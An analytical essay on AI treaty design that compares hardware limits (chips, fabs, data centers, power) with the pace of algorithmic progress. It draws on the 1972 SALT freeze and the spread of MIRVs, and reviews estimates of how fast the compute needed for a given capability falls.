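# Whether AI progress outruns limits on chips, factories, data centers and power

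## What a treaty could limit, and how fast each part changes

Proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) differ over what it should limit. Some would limit the physical things a company needs to build an advanced AI model, which are specialized chips, the factories that make them, the data centers that house them and the electricity that runs them. Others would limit the models themselves or the research that improves them. A new chip factory takes four or five years to build, while the leading companies release new models every few months. Governments negotiate treaties slowly and amend them even more slowly, so it is easier to write lasting rules for the physical things. It remains an open question whether those rules would be enough, or whether a treaty would also have to keep up with each new model.

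Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that computing power is easier to control than algorithms or know-how because it is physical and comes from a narrow supply chain. Egan was writing about American policy toward China, but treaty designers rely on the same point. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would check compliance mainly by following chips from the factory onward. Another reason to limit computing power is that a developer can work out how much computation a training run will take before starting it, while a model's capabilities are unknown until it has been trained. By then the model may be impossible to contain, as *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out. That paper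 is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

Skeptics answer that the same chips do more each year. Egan concedes that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by half about every eight months. A cap that is tight when the treaty is signed therefore allows more capable models over time, even if everyone complies. Developers also improve models after the main stage of training, and they get better answers by letting a model compute for longer, which a count of training operations misses. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as a violation takes less computing power, more actors can commit one, and the buildings they need become harder for inspectors to find. On this view, a hardware limit weakens unless the treaty also covers models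 or research. The camps overlap, since MIRI wants both a ceiling on training runs and restrictions on research, because the ceiling tracks ability better when methods don't change.

### The basic quantities

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, its weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run it. Training means adjusting those numbers until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions. Both come down to arithmetic, and the unit is the FLOP: one operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into training it. ("Compute" on its own is the field's word for computing power.)

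Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, illustrates the scale of AI computing in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. A thousand H100s running for two months at 30% of that speed perform roughly 10^24 FLOP, a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert mixed collections of them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity.

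### From lithography machine to model

Producing an AI model begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Fabrication plants, or fabs, use these machines to make chips. Packaging plants join the processors to stacks of fast memory, and the finished chips go into data centers, which need a power supply. A developer can start training a model only once the chips are installed and powered. Some of these steps involve much longer waits than others.

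| Step | Epoch AI's estimate of the wait |
|---|---|
| Renting up to a few thousand chips from a cloud company | almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about half a year |
| Delivery of lithography equipment | 12–18 months |
| Building a data center for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 years |
| Building a data center that draws more than 1 gigawatt | 1–3 years |
| Re-equipping an existing fab | about 2 years |
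| Building a very large power plant | 2–3 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

The slower steps delay larger plans. Epoch AI estimates, as a rule of thumb, that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the wait. Current trends would produce a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030, but that rule would delay it to about 2035, even without a treaty.

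Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. In October 2026 it warned that its planned output would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up*, 2026). Customers were eager to place orders as far ahead as 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). A buyer who orders now may well wait longer than Epoch AI's 12 to 18 months.

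A chip factory takes years to build and bring into production, as TSMC's Arizona plants show. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors, chose its Phoenix site in 2020, and the first plant there began commercial production in the last quarter of 2024. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) announced that it had started building a second plant, which would make 3-nanometer chips from 2026. That date was later pushed back to 2028. Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 that TSMC had brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers were pressing for chips.

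The building for TSMC's second Arizona plant was complete in 2025. Equipment was not due to start moving in until the last quarter of 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. Temperature, pressure and humidity inside have to hold steady before any production tool goes in, the lithography systems take longest to install and tune, and getting the first group of tools to work together takes months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) adds that customers must also qualify their own designs on the new line. If TSMC keeps to its current date, the second plant will have taken nearly five years from the start of construction to volume production. On December 4, 2026, the company broke ground on a fifth Arizona plant without giving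 a production date. At the second plant's pace, it would be shipping in volume around 2031.

Because a fab takes that long to build, a ban on new fabs would not affect chip output for several years. Existing plants would keep producing, and those nearly finished would join them. But the same delay means that if a government quit the treaty and started building a fab, everyone else would have years of warning.

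Data centers can be built quickly. xAI built its Colossus site in Memphis, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while Epoch AI would have expected it to take one to two years. For the much larger successor nearby, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to late February 2025 and the first working cluster, of about 110,000 Nvidia processors, to October of that year. By mid-June 2026, less than 16 months after clearing began, the site had an estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of power for its computers, although xAI had started with an existing building next door. The company still missed its own target. It had projected reaching a gigawatt in 12 months, but in April 2026, after more than 13 months, the site was at about half that.

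Few builders have matched Colossus's speed. Across the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, with some dates projected. In Saline Township, Michigan, a 1.4-gigawatt campus for OpenAI's Stargate program was still at the foundation stage in March 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* projects completion in the last quarter of 2028. A data center can take as long to build as a fab or as little as a third of a year, so a treaty based on the assumption that data centers take years would have been badly wrong about Colossus.

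Electricity often limits how fast data centers can be built. Gas is popular with developers partly because gas plants can be built fairly quickly, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains, but that depends on getting the turbines. neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, a repost and so only a rough guide, reports that the turbine backlog runs into the early 2030s. It also reports that a typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years and a transmission line about a decade, and that the utility AEP Ohio had to pause data center connections. Some developers find ways around such delays. For Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines just over the state line in Mississippi, which Epoch AI thinks may have been a way to get faster approval.

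AI models are at the end of the chain and change fastest, with new releases weeks apart. Epoch AI lists their release dates and scores them on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, GPT-5.1 98 days later and GPT-5.2 28 days after that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 in the same year, at intervals of 75 and 111 days. The top score on the index rose four times between April and November 2025, with at most 61 days between records.

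Some of those steps were tiny, such as GPT-5 Pro's lead of a third of a point over GPT-5, which is well inside the margin of error. A new version number also does not necessarily mean a model trained from scratch. Whole-number versions come out less often, and almost 29 months passed between GPT-4, in March 2023, and GPT-5. Even so, OpenAI released GPT-4, GPT-5 and two successors to GPT-5 between the day TSMC announced work on its second Arizona plant and the day the first production tools were due there. Epoch AI also found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before.

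### Which links an inspector could count

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, list the very few companies at the upper end of the supply chain: ASML for EUV machines, TSMC for nearly all advanced processors and most of the packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Few of ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, exist. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* accounts for nearly all of them: one at Intel, one at SK Hynix in South Korea, and eight with other partners. Koopmanschap and Barten think a treaty body could track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation and could halt production if tracking failed. They also think nobody can build a secret fab for such chips today, because the plants are too large and complex.

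Big data centers are visible too, largely because of the rows of chillers and fans that cool the chips. By September 2026, the catalog described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI compiled it from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, without any right to inspect the sites, so a treaty body with inspectors should be able to do better.

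Still, outside observation is imprecise. Sharp images of a given site are only occasionally available, and Epoch AI warns that a site's true cooling capacity could be double or half its model's estimate. But in the two cases where Epoch AI had a true figure for comparison, the model was almost exactly right.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the 30% utilization that Epoch AI assumes, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, they would take about four days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft would allow for any training run.

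A developer could also split a forbidden run among several small sites. Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to do this, and it is one of their reasons for tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. If inspectors have followed a chip from the factory, they already have a record of it, whatever kind of building it ends up in.

Models are at the other extreme. A developer can copy a file of weights in moments, and satellites cannot detect the file.

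### Effective compute

One short formula connects the slow part of the chain with the fast one:

E = C × A

C is physical compute. A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute produces, relative to a base year in which A equals 1. E is effective compute, the amount of compute that would have been needed in the base year to get the same result.

Suppose a treaty freezes a company at 100,000 H100-equivalents and A doubles every eight months, the rate Egan cites. In two years, A doubles three times, rising from 1 to 8, and E rises from 100,000 to 800,000. Without adding any chips, the company can then train models that would have taken 800,000 H100-equivalents at the start. To keep E constant, the treaty would have to halve the company's chips every eight months.

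Defenders of hardware limits can use the same calculation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute has recently grown about 2.2-fold a year. Two years at that rate would multiply C by 4.8 and, with A at 8, multiply E by almost 39. Freezing C would cut E's growth to 8-fold, which is much smaller but still substantial.

Estimates of how fast A grows differ. MIRI cites a gain of about threefold a year, close to Egan's figure, and says that growth is much faster in newer data. The formula also treats C and A as independent, but they may well be connected, since researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which require chips. Epoch AI expects slower growth in compute to make new algorithms harder to find. If that effect is strong, a freeze on C also slows A, and the eightfold figure is too high.

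### Four places to put a limit

A treaty could restrict the flow of new chips, the installed stock of chips, the size of a single training run, or the measured ability of a model. The first three limits act on C at different points. The fourth acts on what E produces, so better algorithms do not weaken it.

The flow is the number of new AI chips that leave the factories in a year. It is the easiest of these things to count, for the reasons above, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips keeps working even as the compute needed for a violation falls. But a cap on the flow does not cap the total. If the cap lets factories ship two million chips a year and half a million old ones wear out, the total can still grow by a million and a half each year.

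A limit on the installed stock closes that gap by covering every working AI chip, already some 20 million by one count. Governments would declare their chips when they join, and inspectors would then search for any they left out. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of enforcement to fail, because the smaller a hidden facility is, the more it looks like an ordinary building and the more such buildings inspectors have to check. But if new chips are tracked reliably, inspectors need to search thoroughly only once, at the start.

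A limit on single training runs lets companies own chips but restricts how they use them. MIRI's draft prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach the 10^24 limit, even running constantly at full rated speed, and MIRI thinks a run that long might be detected. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model takes, so any limit is a gamble. It also acknowledges that the rules for counting FLOP are still ambiguous in places, and that the effect of compute spent after pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) is uncertain.

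Everyone in this debate ultimately cares about measured ability, and MIRI says that in an ideal world it would base its thresholds on that. But ability is measured after training, when the weights already exist and someone may already have copied them. The tests are also imperfect. Scher and Thiergart (2024) called the science of evaluating models immature. They also describe a problem peculiar to treaties. An inspector from one country must confirm that the tested model is the one the other country actually uses, without either country revealing its secrets to the other. They suggest running the test inside a sealed area of the chip that executes only code both governments have approved, though they doubt that existing chips are secure enough to keep out a well-resourced state.

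## The 1972 freeze on missile launchers and the spread of multiple warheads

Nuclear arms negotiators faced a similar choice in the late 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit either missile launchers or the warheads on the missiles. In 1972 they froze launchers, which took years to build and, unlike warheads, were visible to satellites. By 1980 launcher numbers had changed little, but the Soviet Union's count of long-range warheads had more than doubled.

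### What the freeze covered

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) ran from November 1969 to May 1972 and produced two agreements, which the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* summarizes. One limited defenses against incoming missiles. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze launchers for five years, including both the silos that hold intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the launch tubes on submarines.

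| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launch tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

Each side could add submarine launch tubes only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers, so the totals stayed at 1,710 for the United States and about 2,360 for the Soviet Union. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, described the gap in March 1973 as a trade in which the Soviets got more launchers and the Americans kept their lead in technology.

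Neither side let the other's inspectors in. Under the treaty text, in FAS's *Interim Agreement*, each country checked the other by "national technical means", meaning satellites and similar equipment. Each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or hide things from it. This worked for silos, which are large and don't move. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) explains that the American side wanted to ban missiles on trucks or trains because they would be hard to verify. The Soviets refused, and the agreement covered neither these missiles nor bombers.

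The agreement also let both countries modernize. Either could put a new missile in an old silo as long as the silo did not grow by more than 10–15 percent. NATO (1973) noted that silo size was the only significant limit on missile quality.

### One missile, several targets

Most early ICBMs carried a single warhead. A new technology, the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The warheads ride on a small maneuvering stage called a bus. After the main rocket burns out and falls away, the bus coasts through space, adjusting its course before it releases each warhead. The warheads then fall to their targets without engines. In satellite images, the silo lid looks the same whether the missile inside has one warhead or ten.

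American planners wanted MIRVs partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. The United States first tested them in August 1968, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016). It began deploying the Minuteman III, with three warheads, in 1970 and the submarine-launched Poseidon, with up to ten, in 1971, according to the Naval Submarine League. The Soviet Union followed in 1974. Its three new missile types carried four, six and eight warheads, according to Soviet archival records cited in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008).

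In 1969, before the talks began, Gerard Smith, who would lead the American delegation, warned that if an agreement leaves some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels." He wanted to ban MIRVs outright. *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memo from March 1970 (Spiers 1970), also favored a ban.

A ban on MIRVs had to come before countries finished testing them. Satellites and radar could detect a test flight, but after testing ended, only inspectors on the ground could tell how many warheads a missile carried. The Soviet Union rejected such inspections as too intrusive. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more within a year, and Nixon refused to pause them.

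Kissinger later gave the administration's reasons for proceeding with MIRVs in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. MIRVs were the one funded program that could counter the Soviet missile buildup, American officials doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten their own, and the Soviets had ignored hints about a ban. The officials also overestimated how much time they had. In March 1973 the CIA director, James Schlesinger, told Nixon that the Soviets had not yet tested a MIRV and would need about two and a half years from the first test to deployment. They deployed one the next year. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) quotes Kissinger telling reporters in December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world."

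### The warhead count under the freeze

The arithmetic has the same form as the formula for effective compute:

W = L × M

L is the number of launchers, M the average number of warheads per launcher, and W the total number of warheads. SALT I held L nearly constant but did not limit M. US Defense Department figures, collected by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), show how W changed.

| Date | US strategic warheads | Soviet strategic warheads |
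|---|---|---|
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| January 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 |
| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

These totals include weapons on bombers, which the freeze did not cover, so they don't isolate the effect of MIRVs. Podvig's figures for Soviet ICBMs isolate it better. Excluding the oldest types, the Soviet Union had 1,416 ICBMs in every year from 1976 to 1979. By the end of that period, almost 500 of them had MIRVs and together carried more than 3,000 warheads. With one warhead each, those missiles would have carried at least 2,500 fewer, a difference that accounts for most of the Soviet increase up to January 1980.

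Even the allies' counts disagreed. In December 1980 the British government told Parliament that the Soviet Union had about 8,500 warheads (Hansard, 1980), 1,500 more than the American figure for the following month. The British had assumed that every missile carried the largest load known for its type, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could open the missiles to check.

The freeze probably slowed the Soviet buildup. During the talks the Soviet Union was deploying some 200 new ICBMs a year, according to FAS. Another five years at that pace would have added 1,000 silos, enough for 4,000 more warheads even at only four per silo. The Soviets might have slowed down anyway, but Schlesinger told Nixon that the agreement had slowed their expansion. Kieninger argues instead that SALT I spurred the arms race. The timing is evidence against this, at least for the American MIRV program, which had its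 first test 15 months before the talks opened.

### How later treaties caught up

Kissinger soon concluded that equal launcher numbers would not be enough. In a paper for President Ford, he warned that they could lead to "a massive technological arms race" in features such as MIRVs (Kissinger, 1974). But limiting MIRVs required a way to count them from outside.

SALT II counted MIRV launchers by missile type. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, whatever its missile carried. The treaty, whose text is in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, due to fall to 2,250. At most 1,200 of these could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs, of which at most 820 could be for ICBMs. Each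 side could develop only one new type of ICBM, and it could not put more warheads on an existing type than it had already tested. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, was allowed ten warheads, although the Soviets had tested it for the release of fourteen, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments*.

The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both countries observed its main limits until 1986, according to *SALT Treaties*. Some American intelligence projections put Soviet ICBM warheads as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. Podvig's figures imply about 5,500 on ICBMs with MIRVs in 1985. SALT II probably helped keep the number down, though the projections may have been too high.

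START I, signed in 1991, was the first of these treaties to cap the total number of warheads. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Negotiators assigned a number of warheads to each missile type, so that an SS-18 counted as ten, and inspectors could check that missiles held no more than their assigned number. The treaty also capped throw-weight, the total weight that a missile force can send toward its targets, at 3,600 metric tons. This limited how many warheads a country could add to its remaining missiles if it broke the treaty. The Soviets had already agreed by 1988 to halve their SS-18 force from 308 to 154, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Forces at the Brink of START*.

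New START, signed in 2010, stopped using assigned warhead numbers for missiles. Each side declared how many warheads each deployed missile actually carried, and inspectors checked a sample. The limit was 1,550 deployed warheads, with each bomber counted as one. The treaty expired in February 2026, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes.

| Agreement | Formal talks | Time taken | What it counted |
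|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | November 1969 – May 1972 | 2½ years | silos and submarine tubes |
| SALT II | November 1972 – June 1979 | 6½ years | launchers and bombers, with lower limits for missiles with MIRVs |
| START I | June 1982 – July 1991 | 9 years | warheads assigned to each missile type, and throw-weight |
| New START | May 2009 – April 2010 | about 1 year | actual warheads on each missile |

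Almost 23 years passed between the first American MIRV test and the signing of a treaty that capped total warheads.

### How far missiles resemble chips

Better algorithms let each chip do more, much as MIRVs let each silo do more, while the number of objects inspectors count stays the same. Some writers who compare nuclear and AI treaties come close to this point. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends updating any compute threshold as algorithms improve. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites START I as a precedent and sets its training limit low to leave a buffer against better algorithms. The nearest parallel is in Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), which likens computing clusters to silos because monitors can see both, and warns that greater efficiency could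 let a legal training run produce what the threshold was meant to prevent. Daley does not mention MIRVs, so the closer comparison between multiple warheads and better algorithms is an inference from the history.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, considers AI a general-purpose capability and thinks the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control does not fit a competition over inputs such as compute, fabs and talent. Inspectors can count compute and fabs, however. It is harder to answer the institute's argument that China, being behind, gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. In 1964 the Soviet Union was behind, and it turned down an American proposal for a freeze because the freeze would have locked in the American lead. Serious bargaining began only when the two sides were near parity.

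Physics also limited MIRVs in a way that has no known equivalent for algorithms, because a missile can lift only so much weight. In 1973 Schlesinger could calculate a worst case from Soviet throw-weight: with American technology, the Soviets could fit 20 small warheads on each of their largest missiles and six on each smaller one, about 12,000 in all. Nobody can do the same calculation for a chip, because nobody knows the least compute that a given ability requires. Dividing a missile's payload also reduced its total explosive power. According to Podvig, the first version of the SS-18 could carry one 20-megaton warhead or ten 0.4-megaton warheads, which total 4 megatons. A better training method need not involve a similar loss.

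MIRVs also spread slowly, because the Soviets had to build each new missile and often rebuild its silo. Their first wave took four or five years. A developer, by contrast, can copy improved software to every chip it owns. The software is also harder to monitor from a distance. SALT II counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as carrying them, which depended on observing test flights, and software has no equivalent test to observe. Barnett (2025) finds that a cap on compute alone is unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods dramatically.

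The pace of negotiation therefore matters more for AI. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, the rate Egan cites, then by the end of a negotiation as long as SALT II's, each chip would do the work that took about 900 at the start. Even after one year, the time New START took, each chip would do the work of nearly three. The rate may not hold for as long as SALT II took, but MIRVs multiplied the warheads on a Soviet ICBM by ten at most.

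The best argument for starting with hardware is that later arms negotiators could reuse earlier work. SALT II copied SALT I's definition of an ICBM launcher almost word for word and added a figure in kilometers. Its limits on MIRVs applied to launchers that both sides already knew how to count, and START I assigned its warheads to missiles in known places. New START's negotiators could finish in a year partly because the two countries had spent 15 years inspecting each other under START I. A register of AI chips could serve the same purpose. Governments that later wanted to limit training runs or the resulting models would already know where the large clusters were and who ran them.

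## Measurements of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The eight-month halving time that Egan cites means the compute needed for a given capability falls almost threefold a year. Other estimates range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take more than 10^24 in three years at the lowest rate and less than 10^20 at the highest. The estimates differ partly because some studies count only one stage of training, and because some track the developers who reach a new level first while others track those who come later.

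### Image classifiers and early language models

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute newer image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, which set a new standard in 2012 for recognizing objects in photographs. They found that the compute needed had fallen by 97.7% by 2019, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. That is a 44-fold reduction in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu later extended the data to 2022 and found that the compute needed had halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year.

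The usual reference for language models is a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which covers only pretraining, from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, or fell 2.83-fold a year, which matches Egan's figure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the total saving at 22,000-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study. It adds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

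Developers were using more compute and better methods at the same time, so researchers have trouble telling how much each contributed to a new model's improvement over the last.

### Estimates from finished models

A model learns to predict text in pretraining, then learns to answer questions, write code and work through problems in post-training. A study of pretraining alone misses the gains from post-training, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looks at how finished models score on benchmarks, the field's standard tests.

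Any one benchmark is useful only for a short time, because early models score close to zero on a hard benchmark and a few years later every new model gets nearly full marks. Ho and colleagues addressed this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale that rates both models' ability and benchmarks' difficulty. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and more capable models should score closer to 100%. Enough models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks that the scale can compare old and new models that had no benchmark in common.

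They then separated compute from methods with a simple equation:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much ability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k required models that differed only in compute. Three such families had enough data, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. Their average k was 0.168. Calculating b for the other models with that value showed that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

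The same figures give a rough estimate of how much a freeze on training compute would slow progress. The best models gained about 0.55 points of ability a year, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better methods alone would still have added about 0.3 points a year. A freeze would therefore have removed a little less than half of the progress, and a 0.55-point gain would have taken almost two years instead of one. This assumes that researchers would keep finding better methods at the same pace, which they might not.

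The sixfold figure is uncertain, mainly because k comes from only twelve models. The first two Llama families give fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different and trusted it less than the others, but had no strong reason to leave it out.

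### How fast others catch up

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures more directly how much less compute later developers need to reach a given capability level once someone has reached it. For models from 2023 to 2025, it uses training compute data from Epoch AI and scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model had, to estimate how fast the minimum fell.

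The median fall across the levels was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60. At those rates, the compute needed halves every two to three months.

Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took about an eleventh as much and did better on the tests. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and running it through the index cost roughly ten times as much, which offset some of the saving in training. Reasoning can't account for all of the training saving, though, because the two models were also about equal before post-training.

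One critic argued that the high figures came from two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Meta and xAI are widely thought to have trained them with huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If a wasteful model is the first to reach a capability level, the next developer to reach it appears to have made a breakthrough, even with ordinary methods. This happened at one level that Grok 3 reached first. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with so much less compute that a week of algorithmic progress could not explain the difference.

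The two models did not explain the overall result. When MIRI left them out, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted this but pointed out that 13 points is a big change from removing two models.

The critic's other complaint, about how widely the estimates vary, is harder to answer. The yearly fall in compute needed for a single capability level ranges from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, and a few estimates are in the billions when less reliable compute figures are included. Algorithms can't plausibly have improved thousands of times faster at one level than at the next, so much of this variation must be noise.

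The noise probably makes the estimate too high. The method always picks the model with the lowest compute, so one underestimate can set the trend for a whole capability level, while an overestimate usually has no effect. Wrong compute figures for a couple of models had raised the estimate in an early version of the analysis to 200-fold. Developers of recent models may also have trained them with these tests in mind. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen only five- to tenfold a year, which MIRI counts as slight evidence for a lower rate.

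The median is therefore a better guide than the average. The analysis's overall estimate for catching up is about 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. The critic's forecast for one level over the following year worked out at about 13-fold. Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix and got a median of about 10-fold, but considered the method unreliable. These estimates share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But even the critic thought threefold was too low for catching up.

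### Why the estimates differ

The most recent estimate is also one of the lowest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models by combining each year's published training methods with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total reduction of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

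| Study | What it covers | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | image classifiers, 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | language models, pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Patel and Han | small language models, pretraining only, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | finished language models, the most capable at each date | 6-fold (range 1–50) |
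| Ho and colleagues | finished language models, the most efficient at each date | 9-fold (range 3–40) |
| MIRI | finished language models, catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The language-model studies that measure only pretraining all find that the compute needed for a given capability falls less than threefold a year, while those that test finished models find sixfold or more. Post-training probably explains part of the gap. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, spread in late 2024 and 2025 and raised test scores without a matching rise in pretraining compute. The period covered by the 2024 study ends before they appeared.

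Matching an existing capability is also easier than reaching it first. A later developer knows that the goal is reachable and may have heard how others reached it. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The compute used to train the stronger model, which may be enormous, isn't counted in the newer model's total. Whether a study should include distilled models depends on its question. Ho and colleagues excluded those they could identify because of this uncounted compute. MIRI included them because developers trying to catch up do have stronger models to learn from.

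Progress among the most capable models is harder to measure directly. Nobody in 2012 used enough compute to show how much that year's methods would have needed to match a 2023 model. Researchers instead train smaller models with the older methods and extrapolate.

Model size also matters, because some methods save little or no compute in a small training run and a lot in a large one (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of 10^25. They think much of the value of better model designs was in making larger runs possible, which a test at that size can't detect. Careful data selection, however, may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han also used only published methods, while the leading companies keep their best ones secret. For these reasons, the 1.9-fold figure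 is weak evidence of how fast the largest developers are improving.

None of these estimates uses data from 2026, when progress may have been faster. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of new capability in recent years. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, trained most of the models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that were the most capable at the time. According to a Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any single run. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding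 years, though more compute could account for some of the acceleration.

### What the rates mean for a limit on training runs

If the compute needed for a capability falls by the same factor every year, then

C(t) = C0 / g^t

If a capability needs compute C0 today and that amount falls by a factor of g each year, it will need C(t) = C0/g^t after t years. A tenfold fall takes 1/log10(g) years.

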